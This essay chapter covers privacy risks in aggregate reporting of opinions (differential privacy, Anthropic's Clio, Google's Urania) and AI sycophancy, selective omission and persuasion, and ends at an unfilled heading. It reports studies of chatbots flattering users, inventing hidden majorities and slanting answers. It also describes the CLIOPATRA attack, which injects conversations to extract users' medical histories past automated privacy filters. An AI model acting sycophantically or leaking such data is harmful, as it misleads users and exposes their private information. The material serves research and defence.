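A total can reveal people's views without naming them. If an assistant tells a manager that all twelve members of his team dislike an office rule, he knows what each of them thinks. Reporting that eleven of the twelve dislike it is hardly safer, because he can still be 92% sure about any member he picks. If the one member who likes the rule hears that total, he can be certain about the other eleven.

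Two totals can together reveal one person's opinion, even if neither does so alone. Suppose a poll in March shows that 7 of the 12 dislike the rule. Maria leaves in April, and a new poll shows 6 of 11. If nobody else has changed their mind, Maria disliked the rule. A result of 7 of 11 would have meant that she didn't. The same thing can happen without anyone leaving. If an assistant had the team's answers and treated each question separately, one user could ask about the whole team and another about everybody except the trainee. By comparing the answers, the two users could work out what the trainee thinks.

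It isn't obvious how large a group must be to protect its members' privacy. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper about Anthropic's system for analysing conversations, treats information as private if it could identify a 100-person village or a 15-person business. In the 2026 appendix, Anthropic argues that the minimum size depends on the subject. Narrowing a finding down to twenty people matters much less if they like swimming than if they want advice on ending a relationship. Disliking an office rule falls somewhere in between, depending on how the manager treats critics.

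All this assumes that the assistant has data about the team. An estimate based on national surveys reveals nothing about the trainee, because it would have been the same if she had never joined. It could still harm her, since a manager who wrongly believes that most of his team is against him may treat them all as opponents.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* turns this comparison, between the answer with a person's data and the answer without them, into a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what is published. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, give the standard definition. Let *x* and *x′* be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record, and let M be a method that produces an answer with some randomness in it. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible answers E,

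Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect more. The number δ (delta) allows for a small chance that the limit fails, and is often zero for simple counts. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, an answer can be at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely with someone's record as without it. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that Maria dislikes the rule, and knows what everybody else thinks. After seeing a count protected this way, he can be at most 2.7 / 3.7 ≈ 73% sure that she dislikes it.

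The usual way to protect a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 / ε, or about 1.4 people at ε = 1. This doesn't depend on the size of the group, so at ε = 1 the standard deviation as a share of *n* people is √2 / n. The figures below assume that the group's size is public.

| People in the group | Standard deviation of the noise, in percentage points | Range that contains 95% of the noise |
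|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | ±25 |
| 20 | 7 | ±15 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | ±0.03 |

Among 10,000 people, the protection barely affects accuracy. In a group of twelve where 7 dislike the rule, there is an 18% chance that the reported figure will fall below half, making the majority look like a minority. The chance of that error is 7% for the employee's team because its majority is larger, at 12 of 20. But if she is told "60%", the true figure might be anywhere from 45% to 75%.

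The protection also weakens each time the system answers with fresh noise. The values of ε add up, so ten answers at ε = 1 allow a ratio of e^10, or about 22,000. A manager could ask a hundred times and average the answers, and the result would usually differ from the true count by only a fraction of a person. To prevent this, a system using this method would have to save its first noisy answer and repeat it to everyone who asked.

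### How Anthropic analyses conversations

Some of the employee's colleagues may have complained about the rule to the same assistant she is using. In DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), a survey of nearly 2,000 American adults, 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from people such as close friends, parents or doctors. DuckDuckGo sells a rival chatbot that it advertises as private, so it benefits from such findings. Still, if the figure is roughly right, AI companies store many opinions that their users have hidden from the people around them.

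Anthropic's Clio is the best-documented system for studying such conversations in bulk. Suppose a user at a small accounting firm asks Claude to help her write to her manager, whom she names, about the firm's attendance rule. A model first answers set questions about the conversation, such as what the user wants, and leaves out private details as instructed. It might write "draft a complaint about an office attendance rule". Clio converts these answers into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar answers, and groups them with a standard clustering method. It then discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.

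Another model reads samples from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details. A model then checks the summaries and removes any that still contain such details. Clio sorts the groups into broader categories. The analyst might see a heading such as "Help with workplace attendance policies" and the number of conversations under it, but not the user's message or her manager's name.

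Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they knew, and it put 94% of them in the right category. In a check of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final output. But they didn't use differential privacy, because it is hard to apply to written descriptions. Clio instead relies on several imperfect safeguards, in the hope that one will catch what another misses.

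These safeguards apply to published research, which is designed to prevent conversations from being traced to individual users. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that the company also runs a version of Clio to improve its safety systems, and that a small number of authorised staff can trace this version's results to individual accounts.

### The 2026 pilot and its privacy audit

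Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let a few outsiders design studies with it. In a pilot (Anthropic, 2026), groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote the questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only categories and totals. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but the researchers were free to publish results that embarrassed the company.

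The pilot shows how hard it is to study attitudes in conversations that researchers may not read. Because the researchers couldn't compare Claude's answers with the original text, they tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when Claude applied them to its own users' conversations, which are less casual than those in WildChat. Anthropic removed the results of one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

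According to the appendix, two runs on the same data will produce different groups, and nobody validated the system's accuracy for users' emotional states. The 94% figure is about topics, so it gives no reason to trust a table of what users privately think about their employers.

Anthropic's staff read every description before releasing it. The company then gave the material to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify users. They couldn't identify anyone or find a breach of the company's *threat model*, a document that sets out which harms the system should prevent and what an attacker might know and do. However, they did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source software project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users in a group substantially.

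Under the threat model, it is a harm to link a named person to a conversation or to learn a sensitive fact about a recognisable small group, such as a local religious congregation. Recovering a hidden total is not automatically a harm. If Anthropic reports that 70 of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29 showed medium, anyone can work out that the remaining one showed high frustration. This exposes nobody when the 100 users are strangers scattered across the world, but in the employee's office the same subtraction might identify someone.

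### The Cliopatra study

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) assumed a more capable attacker and reached a less reassuring conclusion. The study ran a local copy of Clio on real conversations from WildChat mixed with synthetic medical ones. Its attacker could add conversations to the data and knew a target's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker could extract the target's medical history from the summaries in up to 65% of cases, compared with 22% for a baseline method. The extracted answers were almost always right, and the automatic privacy check missed even major leaks.

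Annamalai and colleagues told Anthropic about the attack before publishing. The company questioned how feasible it was but acknowledged the overall risk, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter limits on access. Annamalai and colleagues doubt this will be enough without a formal guarantee, because filters can't catch every private detail and attackers can adapt.

Annamalai and colleagues also argue that the Imperial College audit doesn't rule out their attack. In its threat model, Anthropic considers outsiders who add conversations, but dismisses the risk as far out of proportion to the reward, because it takes only a small random sample of a huge number of conversations and reveals the dates only afterwards. It separately considers a malicious researcher, who could know more about a study in advance. Annamalai and colleagues worry about someone who combines the two roles, such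 as a researcher's acquaintance. Anthropic's published reasoning doesn't fully answer this concern, but the experiment doesn't show that the attack would work on the live system. The local copy had no human reviewers, and the number of vulnerable conversations fell as the dataset grew.

Several informal safeguards don't necessarily add up to strong protection, because one attack can defeat them all. Annamalai and colleagues think systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google share some of these weaknesses in principle, though they didn't attack those systems. So a company shouldn't promise users that their private opinions will stay anonymous just because nobody has yet identified anyone.

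### Google's Urania

Urania, which Liu and colleagues developed at Google Research, attempts the same task as Clio with a mathematical guarantee of privacy. It converts conversations into lists of numbers and uses a differentially private method to find the centre of each group. It adds noise to the size of each group and drops groups that appear too small. A model then reads a sample of conversations from each remaining group and picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common keywords. Another model writes a summary from these keywords alone.

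The last model receives no conversations, so it can't leak anything that the keywords don't contain, even if it doesn't follow its instructions. The privacy guarantee therefore doesn't depend on any model's behaviour. The total ε is the sum of the values for finding the centres, counting the groups and counting the keywords. If each is one third, the total is 1.

The guarantee protects each conversation rather than each user, so people have less protection the more chats they express an opinion in. If the accountant complained about the rule in three separate chats, the limit on what the output could reveal about all three together would be e^3, or about 20, instead of 2.7, ignoring δ.

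Urania's summaries can also be less detailed, because keywords such as "attendance, manager, complaint" give less information about users' objections than a sentence would. Noise can make an empty group look large enough to keep. The system then chooses the group's keywords at random and describes a subject that nobody raised. A higher size threshold makes this rarer but also removes more real groups.

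Annamalai and colleagues acknowledge that formal guarantees make results less useful, often most for unusual people and underrepresented groups, and that nobody has settled how to choose ε. Kairouz is an author of both papers, so *CLIOPATRA* isn't entirely independent support for Urania's approach. But the arithmetic above supports a similar conclusion. Differential privacy works well for national totals but badly for teams, where people have the most to fear from each other.

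### Consent and legal demands

Both systems protect people's privacy in what a company publishes, but they don't settle whether the company should have analysed the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues rely on Anthropic's privacy policy, which allows the company to study anonymised totals. People who accept a privacy policy have agreed to much less than people who sit down for an interview about their opinions, as the participants in Anthropic's large interview study did. For the part of the 2026 pilot that covered Claude Code, its programming tool, Anthropic used only conversations from people who had opted in to letting it use their data to improve its models. Even they may not have expected a study of their attitudes.

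Users can't give consent for the people they write about. The accountant's manager never agreed to appear in her chat, and the man who spoke in confidence over lunch never agreed to appear in the employee's. A company can remove their names before publishing a total, but it still holds the original conversations.

Courts can demand the original conversation, but only 25% of respondents to DuckDuckGo's survey knew that law enforcement can subpoena AI chats. Chats can also become public in a lawsuit, and employers can access accounts they provide for work, according to the survey. If an employee confides in her company's assistant because it seems less judgmental than her manager, her manager may be able to read what she wrote.

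Differential privacy limits what someone can learn about any one user from a published total, but it doesn't protect the conversations themselves from a subpoena or a leak. A chatbot company could protect users better by deleting conversations quickly or never storing them, but outside researchers would then have less to study, and investigators would find it harder to trace misuse. A company that wanted to publish totals about sensitive opinions would also have a reason to keep the records that dissenters most need it to delete.

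### When an accurate total endangers people

Suppose an AI company publishes figures showing that 40% of people in one region privately oppose the government, compared with 5% elsewhere. It names nobody, and both figures are accurate. If the police then question people at random in that region, they will find eight times as many opponents as they would elsewhere. Differential privacy adds noise to protect each resident, but the noise wouldn't hide this difference, because the method is designed to preserve facts about large groups.

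Anthropic's threat model explicitly leaves out most such harms. It treats patterns among large numbers of anonymous users as the proper subject of research, and leaves concerns about group privacy to the people who design and approve each study. This is reasonable for its example of a pattern, that some Claude users are looking for jobs, but much less reassuring when the pattern concerns a banned religion. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that totals could reveal sensitive information about a community without revealing anything about any one person, and the version of Clio they describe doesn't support analysis by location.

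A total can also protect dissenters. If everyone learns that 60% of the country opposes the government, opponents know that the police can't arrest them all, and some may start the kind of cascade that Kuran describes. A figure of 5% may do the opposite, by showing both the police and the dissenters how small the opposition is. Such a figure can do harm even if it is accurate, so a small minority might reasonably prefer not to be counted.

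Who sees the figure matters too. If only the government has it, perhaps because it ordered a company to hand it over, officials learn where opposition is growing while the opponents still think they are alone. An employer could similarly ask the company's assistant which office complains most about the attendance rule, then close that office. Publishing the figure at least gives the people it describes the same information, though not the same power to act on it.

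### Why users are not a sample of the public

A company has less reason to accept these risks because its users' conversations aren't a good guide to what the public privately thinks. People choose whether to use an assistant and what to discuss with it. Tamkin and colleagues caution that their results may not apply even to users of other AI systems. Anthropic left business accounts out of the 2026 pilot, so it did not cover conversations people have with Claude on their employers' accounts, where questions about office rules might well come up.

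The people who raise a subject also differ from those who don't. Someone who dislikes an attendance rule may want help with a complaint, while someone who likes it has little reason to mention it. Suppose 10,000 office workers use an assistant and 20% of them dislike such rules. If 10% of these critics discuss the rules with it, compared with 1% of everyone else, then 200 critics and 80 others would bring up the subject, and 71% of those who did would be critics. The company could conclude that most of the workers privately dislike the rules, when 80% have no objection.

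This error is the opposite of the one in the earlier example about training data, where a hidden majority looked like a small minority. If the company published the 71% with differential privacy, the noise would move the figure by less than one percentage point, so the figure would still be about 51 points too high.

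## False claims of hidden majorities and other manipulation

A company that published that 71% figure would wrongly tell the public that most office workers secretly dislike attendance rules, and few people could check the claim. If an assistant tells a team member that most of her colleagues openly criticise a rule, she can check by listening at a meeting. But that won't help her check a claim that they secretly dislike it, because she may hear them praise the rule whether or not the claim is true.

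Suppose the employee thinks there is a 50% chance that most of her team secretly dislikes the rule, and then a week passes in which nobody criticises it. If most of them dislike the rule and hide it, the chance of such a week might be 90%. If most of them like it, the chance might be 95%. Her estimate should therefore fall only slightly, to

(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.49

Silence is slight evidence against the claim that most people secretly oppose a rule. But someone who already believes the claim can easily take silence as support for it, since people who are afraid keep quiet. She can even count a colleague who says he likes the rule as one more person pretending.

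An anonymous vote would settle whether a hidden majority exists, but people who ask an assistant what others secretly think have rarely held one. If they do, and the vote shows no hidden majority, a firm believer can still say that the others didn't trust it to be anonymous.

### How a false claim can come to look true

Unlike most false claims, a false claim about hidden opinion can change the facts it describes. It can change who speaks, and other people judge opinion by what they hear. Telling people that sales have risen, by contrast, doesn't alter last month's sales.

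Suppose only six of the employee's twenty colleagues dislike the office rule and fourteen like it. Several of them ask the company's assistant, which wrongly says that about 70% of the team secretly dislikes the rule, and the claim spreads. The opponents now expect support if they speak up, while the supporters worry about looking like the manager's favourites.

| | Dislike the rule | Like the rule | Share who dislike it |
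|---|---|---|---|
| Private opinion, before and after | 6 | 14 | 30% |
| People who speak at the meeting before the claim | 1 | 7 | 13% |
| People who speak at the meeting after the claim | 5 | 2 | 71% |

Nobody has changed their mind, but a manager who attends the second meeting will hear five critics and two supporters and conclude that the assistant was right. An assistant that reads the minutes could make the same mistake and then cite them as evidence. Comparing the two meetings wouldn't help much, because a real hidden majority that had just started speaking up would leave a similar record.

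An anonymous poll would still show 30% at first. But if eight of the fourteen supporters gradually adopted the view they now hear most often, as the men in the third Princeton study seem to have done, the figure would rise to 70% and the claim would become true. To find out whether it was false when the assistant made it, a researcher would need a poll from before then.

How far this goes depends on people's thresholds for speaking and on how many of them believe the claim. If only the employee hears it, she will probably speak up alone. There is some evidence that figures about agreement affect people who see them. In an experiment with 144 people on simulated discussion threads, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, found that showing the percentage of commenters who agreed made social influence stronger. In the Pittsburgh experiment, news of a local Trump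 win changed what people would do in public but hardly affected what they did anonymously, which is the pattern in the table.

### Users who want to hear that others agree

An assistant might make a false claim like this out of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose a user thinks companies should cut the pay of anyone who works from home, a view that 5% of office workers share, and asks whether most people secretly agree. A sycophantic assistant might answer that many do but don't dare to say so. The user will probably like this answer more than the truth, and it would also explain why he has never met anyone who agrees with him.

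Early chatbots also had this tendency. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave opinionated statements to five of them, which agreed about three times as often as they disagreed. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 later models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the writer of every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

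The models therefore often contradicted a majority whose verdict was known. The study by Cheng and colleagues is good evidence of a general tendency to approve of what users have done, but it is only indirect evidence about false majorities, because it did not measure whether the models exaggerated how many people would agree. Developers have also released newer models since the study.

Even a user who reasons carefully can go wrong, as *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains. An unbiased source takes its examples from the world as it is, while a sycophantic model picks examples that fit what the user has said he believes. Suppose the assistant shows the man three posts by people who want to cut the pay of home workers. If he takes them for a random sample, he will reason that three out of three is far more likely if 60% of workers agree with him than if 5%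 do:

0.6³ / 0.05³ = 1,728

The three posts are no evidence of a hidden majority, because the model was searching for posts that agreed with him and would have found three whether or not that majority existed. They look like overwhelming independent support, but the model selected them to match his own belief.

Users may not notice when a chatbot manipulates them. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments in which chatbots instructed to validate users made their political attitudes more extreme and certain. One-sided facts seem to have caused most of this effect, while validation mostly made the chats more enjoyable. Participants tended to see the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

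*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) points out that ordinary models, without such instructions, had no effect on political attitudes in that research. Its own results are also more reassuring. About 1,500 Americans faced decisions such as how much to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who used the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. A version instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but didn't leave them further apart than having no chat.

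Conlon and Schwardmann think that users learn something from the arguments and discount the flattery. This probably works less well for claims about hidden majorities. An assistant that flatters an investor may still mention a risk he had overlooked, and he can judge whether the risk matters. If it only tells him that most people secretly agree with him, he has no argument to judge. Discounting flattery may also take practice, since people who used AI at least once a week converged more than those who used it less.

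### Choosing which hidden majorities to mention

An assistant can also mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose polls have found ten hidden majorities in a country, five for left-wing views and five for right-wing views. If an assistant mentions four from the left and one from the right, each statement is accurate, but its users will come to think that people who hide their opinions are mostly left-wing. Checking each statement won't reveal the problem, which is in what the assistant left out. As the researcher David Rand says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

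This can happen without anyone intending it. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, March 2026) reported an experiment with 1,912 Americans. Participants read accurate summaries of two historical events, a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968 for more teaching about ethnic minorities. Some read Wikipedia's version and others read one written by GPT-4o. They then gave their opinions on related questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

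| Summary | Average opinion afterwards |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a deliberately conservative framing | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o with no political instructions | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o with a deliberately liberal framing | 3.67 |

The ordinary GPT-4o summaries moved opinion by a tenth of a point, about half as much as the deliberately liberal ones. The effect was small and wasn't statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. The comparison also doesn't show which version was neutral, since Wikipedia's editors have their own opinions. Karell says in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) that the effects are modest but could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test repeated use.

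The study examined how a model framed events, not which polls it mentioned. Still, if emphasis alone can shift opinions about a strike in 1919, an assistant's choice of polls could plausibly shift beliefs about what other people think. Developers can look for this bias with tests for slant, but only if they compare answers across many subjects.

A company can also create a slant on purpose. Shu and colleagues mention Grok, xAI's chatbot, which produced racist and antisemitic material after its instructions were changed to permit "politically incorrect" claims. The public soon noticed. An instruction to leave out polls that embarrass the company would be much harder to notice, because users would see only that the assistant said little about the subject.

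Businesses that build products on somebody else's model have the same power. The employee's firm could instruct its assistant to cite only surveys in which staff say they enjoy working in an office. She might then conclude that she was unusual, though she would have learned otherwise from the surveys it left out.

A government could do more damage because it can influence every assistant in the country. It might let them report hidden support for its policies but make them refuse questions about hidden opposition. Its supporters would speak more confidently, while its opponents would still think they were almost alone. Governments already take an interest in what models say about politics. In July 2025, President Trump issued an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on the AI that federal agencies buy. It doesn't tell assistants which polls to mention, but a developer that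 wants government contracts has a reason to avoid answers that officials might call biased.

### How much chatbots change opinions

False or selective claims matter more if people believe them. Two research groups published large experiments on this in December 2025, one in *Science* and the other in *Nature*.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) describes a study in which nearly 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 models. The models tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. On average, the conversations raised agreement with the position by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

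The models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals. Adapting the argument to the individual added less than one point. The models' factual claims were accurate 81% of the time, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinion by about 16 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

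The false claims may not have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. Inaccuracy may increase because a model produces claims faster than it can get them right. An assistant's users could still be misled, because an invented figure for hidden opinion could be one of twenty claims in a conversation, and few people would check them all.

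The *Nature* study tested chatbots that argued for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the American conversations raised support for a candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of this remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising usually shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The American effect was smaller than in the British experiments, probably because most people already had firm opinions of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. In Massachusetts, where the chatbots argued about legalising psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than 10 points.

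Most of the chatbots' claims in the *Nature* study were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more false claims, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts. So telling a model to be truthful doesn't guarantee that it will be equally accurate whichever side it supports. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which makes the results more impressive in one way, but people outside an experiment can close the chat or ask someone else.

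In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes. The AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Its advantage over debaters who had received further coaching disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and keep its messages to about 50 words. This is further evidence that the AI's persuasiveness comes from the amount of information it can supply.

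In all these experiments, the chatbots tried to persuade people about policies or candidates. An assistant answering the employee has no such aim, and none of the experiments measured beliefs about what other people think. They show what a company or campaign could do if it wanted people to believe in a hidden majority, but they don't estimate the effect of ordinary answers.

### When people distrust the source

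A chatbot is less persuasive to people who think it is biased against their political side. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with a version of ChatGPT that tried to correct an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning also described political donations or remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and showed a photograph of him beside a politician from that party.

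That warning reduced persuasion by 28%. Without it, 34% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22% of those who saw it. People who saw the warning kept paying attention, and they wrote more and argued back more. A milder message saying that AI systems can have various biases made almost no difference. The general disclaimers that assistants often add to their answers may therefore offer little protection against a false claim.

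Distrust also makes people less likely to accept accurate claims. The chatbot in this experiment had instructions to be truthful and to argue for the consensus among economists, so the warning left more people with their misconceptions. Someone could likewise discredit an accurate report of a hidden majority by calling the assistant partisan. When the claim is false, distrust is only a partial defence, because the chatbot kept most of its influence even after the strongest warning.

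### One model's error and many pollsters' errors

Pollsters get public opinion wrong too, but their errors partly cancel out when some figures are too high and others too low. If a model gives everyone the same wrong figure, nothing offsets the error.

Suppose *n* sources estimate the same percentage, each with a typical error of σ points, and let ρ be the correlation between any two sources' errors. At ρ = 0 the errors are independent, and at ρ = 1 all the sources make the same error. The typical error of their average is

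σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

With ten pollsters and a typical error of 4 points each, the average has a typical error of 1.3 points if the errors are independent. Pollsters' errors are not fully independent, because the same sorts of people refuse to answer all of them. If the correlation between errors were 0.5, the average would have a typical error of 3.0 points, and even a thousand pollsters would only reduce it to 2.8. With a correlation of 1, the error stays at 4 points however many sources there are, so a million answers from one model that always gives the same figure are no better than a single answer.

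They can seem much better, though. If the employee hears from an assistant that 60% of office workers dislike attendance rules, and three colleagues have heard the same figure, she seems to have four sources, but she has only one if they all used the same assistant. Switching to another company's assistant might not help, since different models can share an error. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, average sycophancy was about the same as in the model they had tested.

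Sycophancy can also mislead every user even when its errors cancel out on average. Suppose opinion on a rule is evenly split, and an assistant tells each user that 65% of people agree with them. Supporters hear that 65% support the rule, and opponents hear that 35% do. These answers average to the true 50%, but every user has the wrong figure and thinks they are in the majority.

One advantage of relying on a single model is that its developer can correct an error for everyone at once, which nobody can do for ten pollsters. But somebody has to notice the error first, and when every answer agrees, no outlier draws attention to it.

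### Faked agreement

Outsiders don't need to control an AI assistant to make it look as if many people are independently voicing the same view. Suppose 200 office workers post in an online forum about attendance rules, and 40 of them oppose the rules. If someone adds 240 fake accounts that also oppose them, 280 of the 440 accounts are opposed, and a 20% minority looks like a 64% majority. This makes it easier to believe the false claim that most workers secretly oppose the rules.

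Schroeder, Cha and colleagues call this a "synthetic consensus" in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), published in *Science* in 2026. They define a *malicious AI swarm* as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can operate across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts could often be detected because they posted the same text at the same times. A swarm could give each account its own history, slang and posting habits, and place accounts in separate communities so that agreement seemed to come from many different groups.

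Past campaigns are a reason for some caution about the effects. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes some of the limits on such operations, including their cost and the time people need to write posts. Much of their paper is about what swarms could do, which they separate from trends that researchers have already documented. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, which discusses Mali and Ethiopia, still described the full capabilities of swarms as "emerging rather than entrenched".

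Fake posts can also affect assistants' answers. An assistant that searches the forum would find 64% of the accounts opposed, and a model later trained on the posts could learn the same false split. Schroeder and colleagues think that some propagandists already write for machines. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of web domains with awkward layouts and few human visitors, which suggests that it is meant mainly for the software that collects text for AI models. If this works, a user who doubts the posts and asks an assistant for a second opinion may get the same propaganda from a source she trusts more.

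Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms look for suspicious coordination between accounts instead of judging whether posts are true. They also propose optional "AI shields", which would label posts that probably come from a swarm and let users hide them. They expect attackers to adapt, so they aim to make swarms more expensive and easier to discover rather than to stop them all.

Software that detects bots might mislabel members of a hidden majority when they start to speak, because real protests often begin with a sudden burst of similar messages, which can look like coordination. The majority's opponents would have an incentive to agree with the label.

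## The arguments for answering, volunteering and staying silent

An honest assistant with a sound survey still has to decide when to mention it. Suppose an anonymous, recent and well-run survey shows that 60% of a country's office workers privately dislike attendance rules, while the average guess is 20%. An assistant could pass this on in three ways.

The assistant *answers* if the employee asks what office workers really think of such rules and it tells her. It *volunteers* if she asks only for help with an email praising her company's rule and it adds the survey result. It *campaigns* if its developer wants the country to stop believing that office workers like these rules and has it bring up the survey whenever anyone mentions an office. The assistant could use the same sentence about the 60% each time, but in the first case the employee chose the subject, and in the last the information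 serves the developer's purpose.

At scale, volunteering can become something like campaigning. One unprompted remark helps or annoys one user, but a rule that produces the same remark in ten million conversations could change what a country believes about itself, even if no one intended it. The developer's aim still matters, because it determines whether the developer will check that the remark helped users or that it shifted the country's beliefs.

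### Reasons to tell people

The simplest argument is that the employee will choose better with accurate information. She may be deciding whether to complain, keep quiet or look for another job, and if she thinks only 20% of office workers share her view, she is relying on a false belief. This argument doesn't require the assistant to have an opinion about the rule.

The best reply is that accurate information can still hurt her, because she may speak up and find that nobody joins in. But the assistant can warn her that people who dislike a rule often won't say so in a meeting, and keeping the figure from her would mean making the decision for her. The argument for telling her covers nearly all answering, and it covers volunteering when the information bears on a decision she is making. It applies if she writes that she will praise the rule because everybody else likes it, since her reason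 is the error itself, but not if she only wants her grammar checked. It doesn't support campaigns, which aim to reach people whether or not they have anything to decide.

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes a broader argument. Mill feared the "tyranny of the prevailing opinion and feeling" as well as the tyranny of governments. He wrote that social pressure doesn't root out unpopular opinions but "induces men to disguise them". The accepted view then goes unchallenged, and even people who are right forget why. On this argument, a false consensus harms those who agree with it as well as those who don't, and a survey can help by showing silent people that others share their views.

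Mill's premises also support an objection, because he opposed deferring to what others think, and giving people a percentage encourages this. A worker who praised the rule because she thought 80% of people liked it might condemn it after hearing that 60% don't, without having thought about the rule either time. An assistant following Mill would therefore give people's reasons along with the number. His argument supports answering and some volunteering, but it is a poor basis for campaigns, because a company that tells ten million people what everyone else believes is applying the kind of pressure he feared.

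In his 1995 book, Kuran argues that hidden dissent harms a society because policies that most people dislike survive when nobody openly opposes them. He adds that people who hide an opinion also hide the facts behind it, which makes public discussion worse, and that the apparent calm can end in a sudden upheaval. The economist Glenn Loury, in *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse*, describes how this might have affected American universities in the 1980s, when students demanded that they sell their shares in companies doing business in South Africa. University presidents who hated apartheid but doubted that selling would help had reason to keep quiet, because the people who openly resisted selling were increasingly those with little record of opposing racism. Loury claims that universities often adopted the policy without examining its effects, not that it was a mistake. He names no president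 who hid such doubts, so the example is useful as an illustration but weaker as evidence.

Only Kuran's argument could justify a campaign, because these costs fall on everyone. Answering people separately in private chats may not reduce the costs much, since it doesn't create common knowledge. The objection is that nobody can predict what a campaign would lead to. Iran's revolution, one of Kuran's examples, replaced the Shah with a government under which many people again hid their views.

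Loury (2026), in *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, gives a smaller example. The founders of the University of Austin wanted to escape the conformity of other campuses, but according to press reports dissent became difficult there too. Loury, who sits on one of its advisory boards, hopes the reports are wrong but thinks a new institution will produce its own conformity unless it changes what people lose by disagreeing. A campaign that corrected one false consensus could leave those incentives in place.

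### Reasons to leave opinions alone

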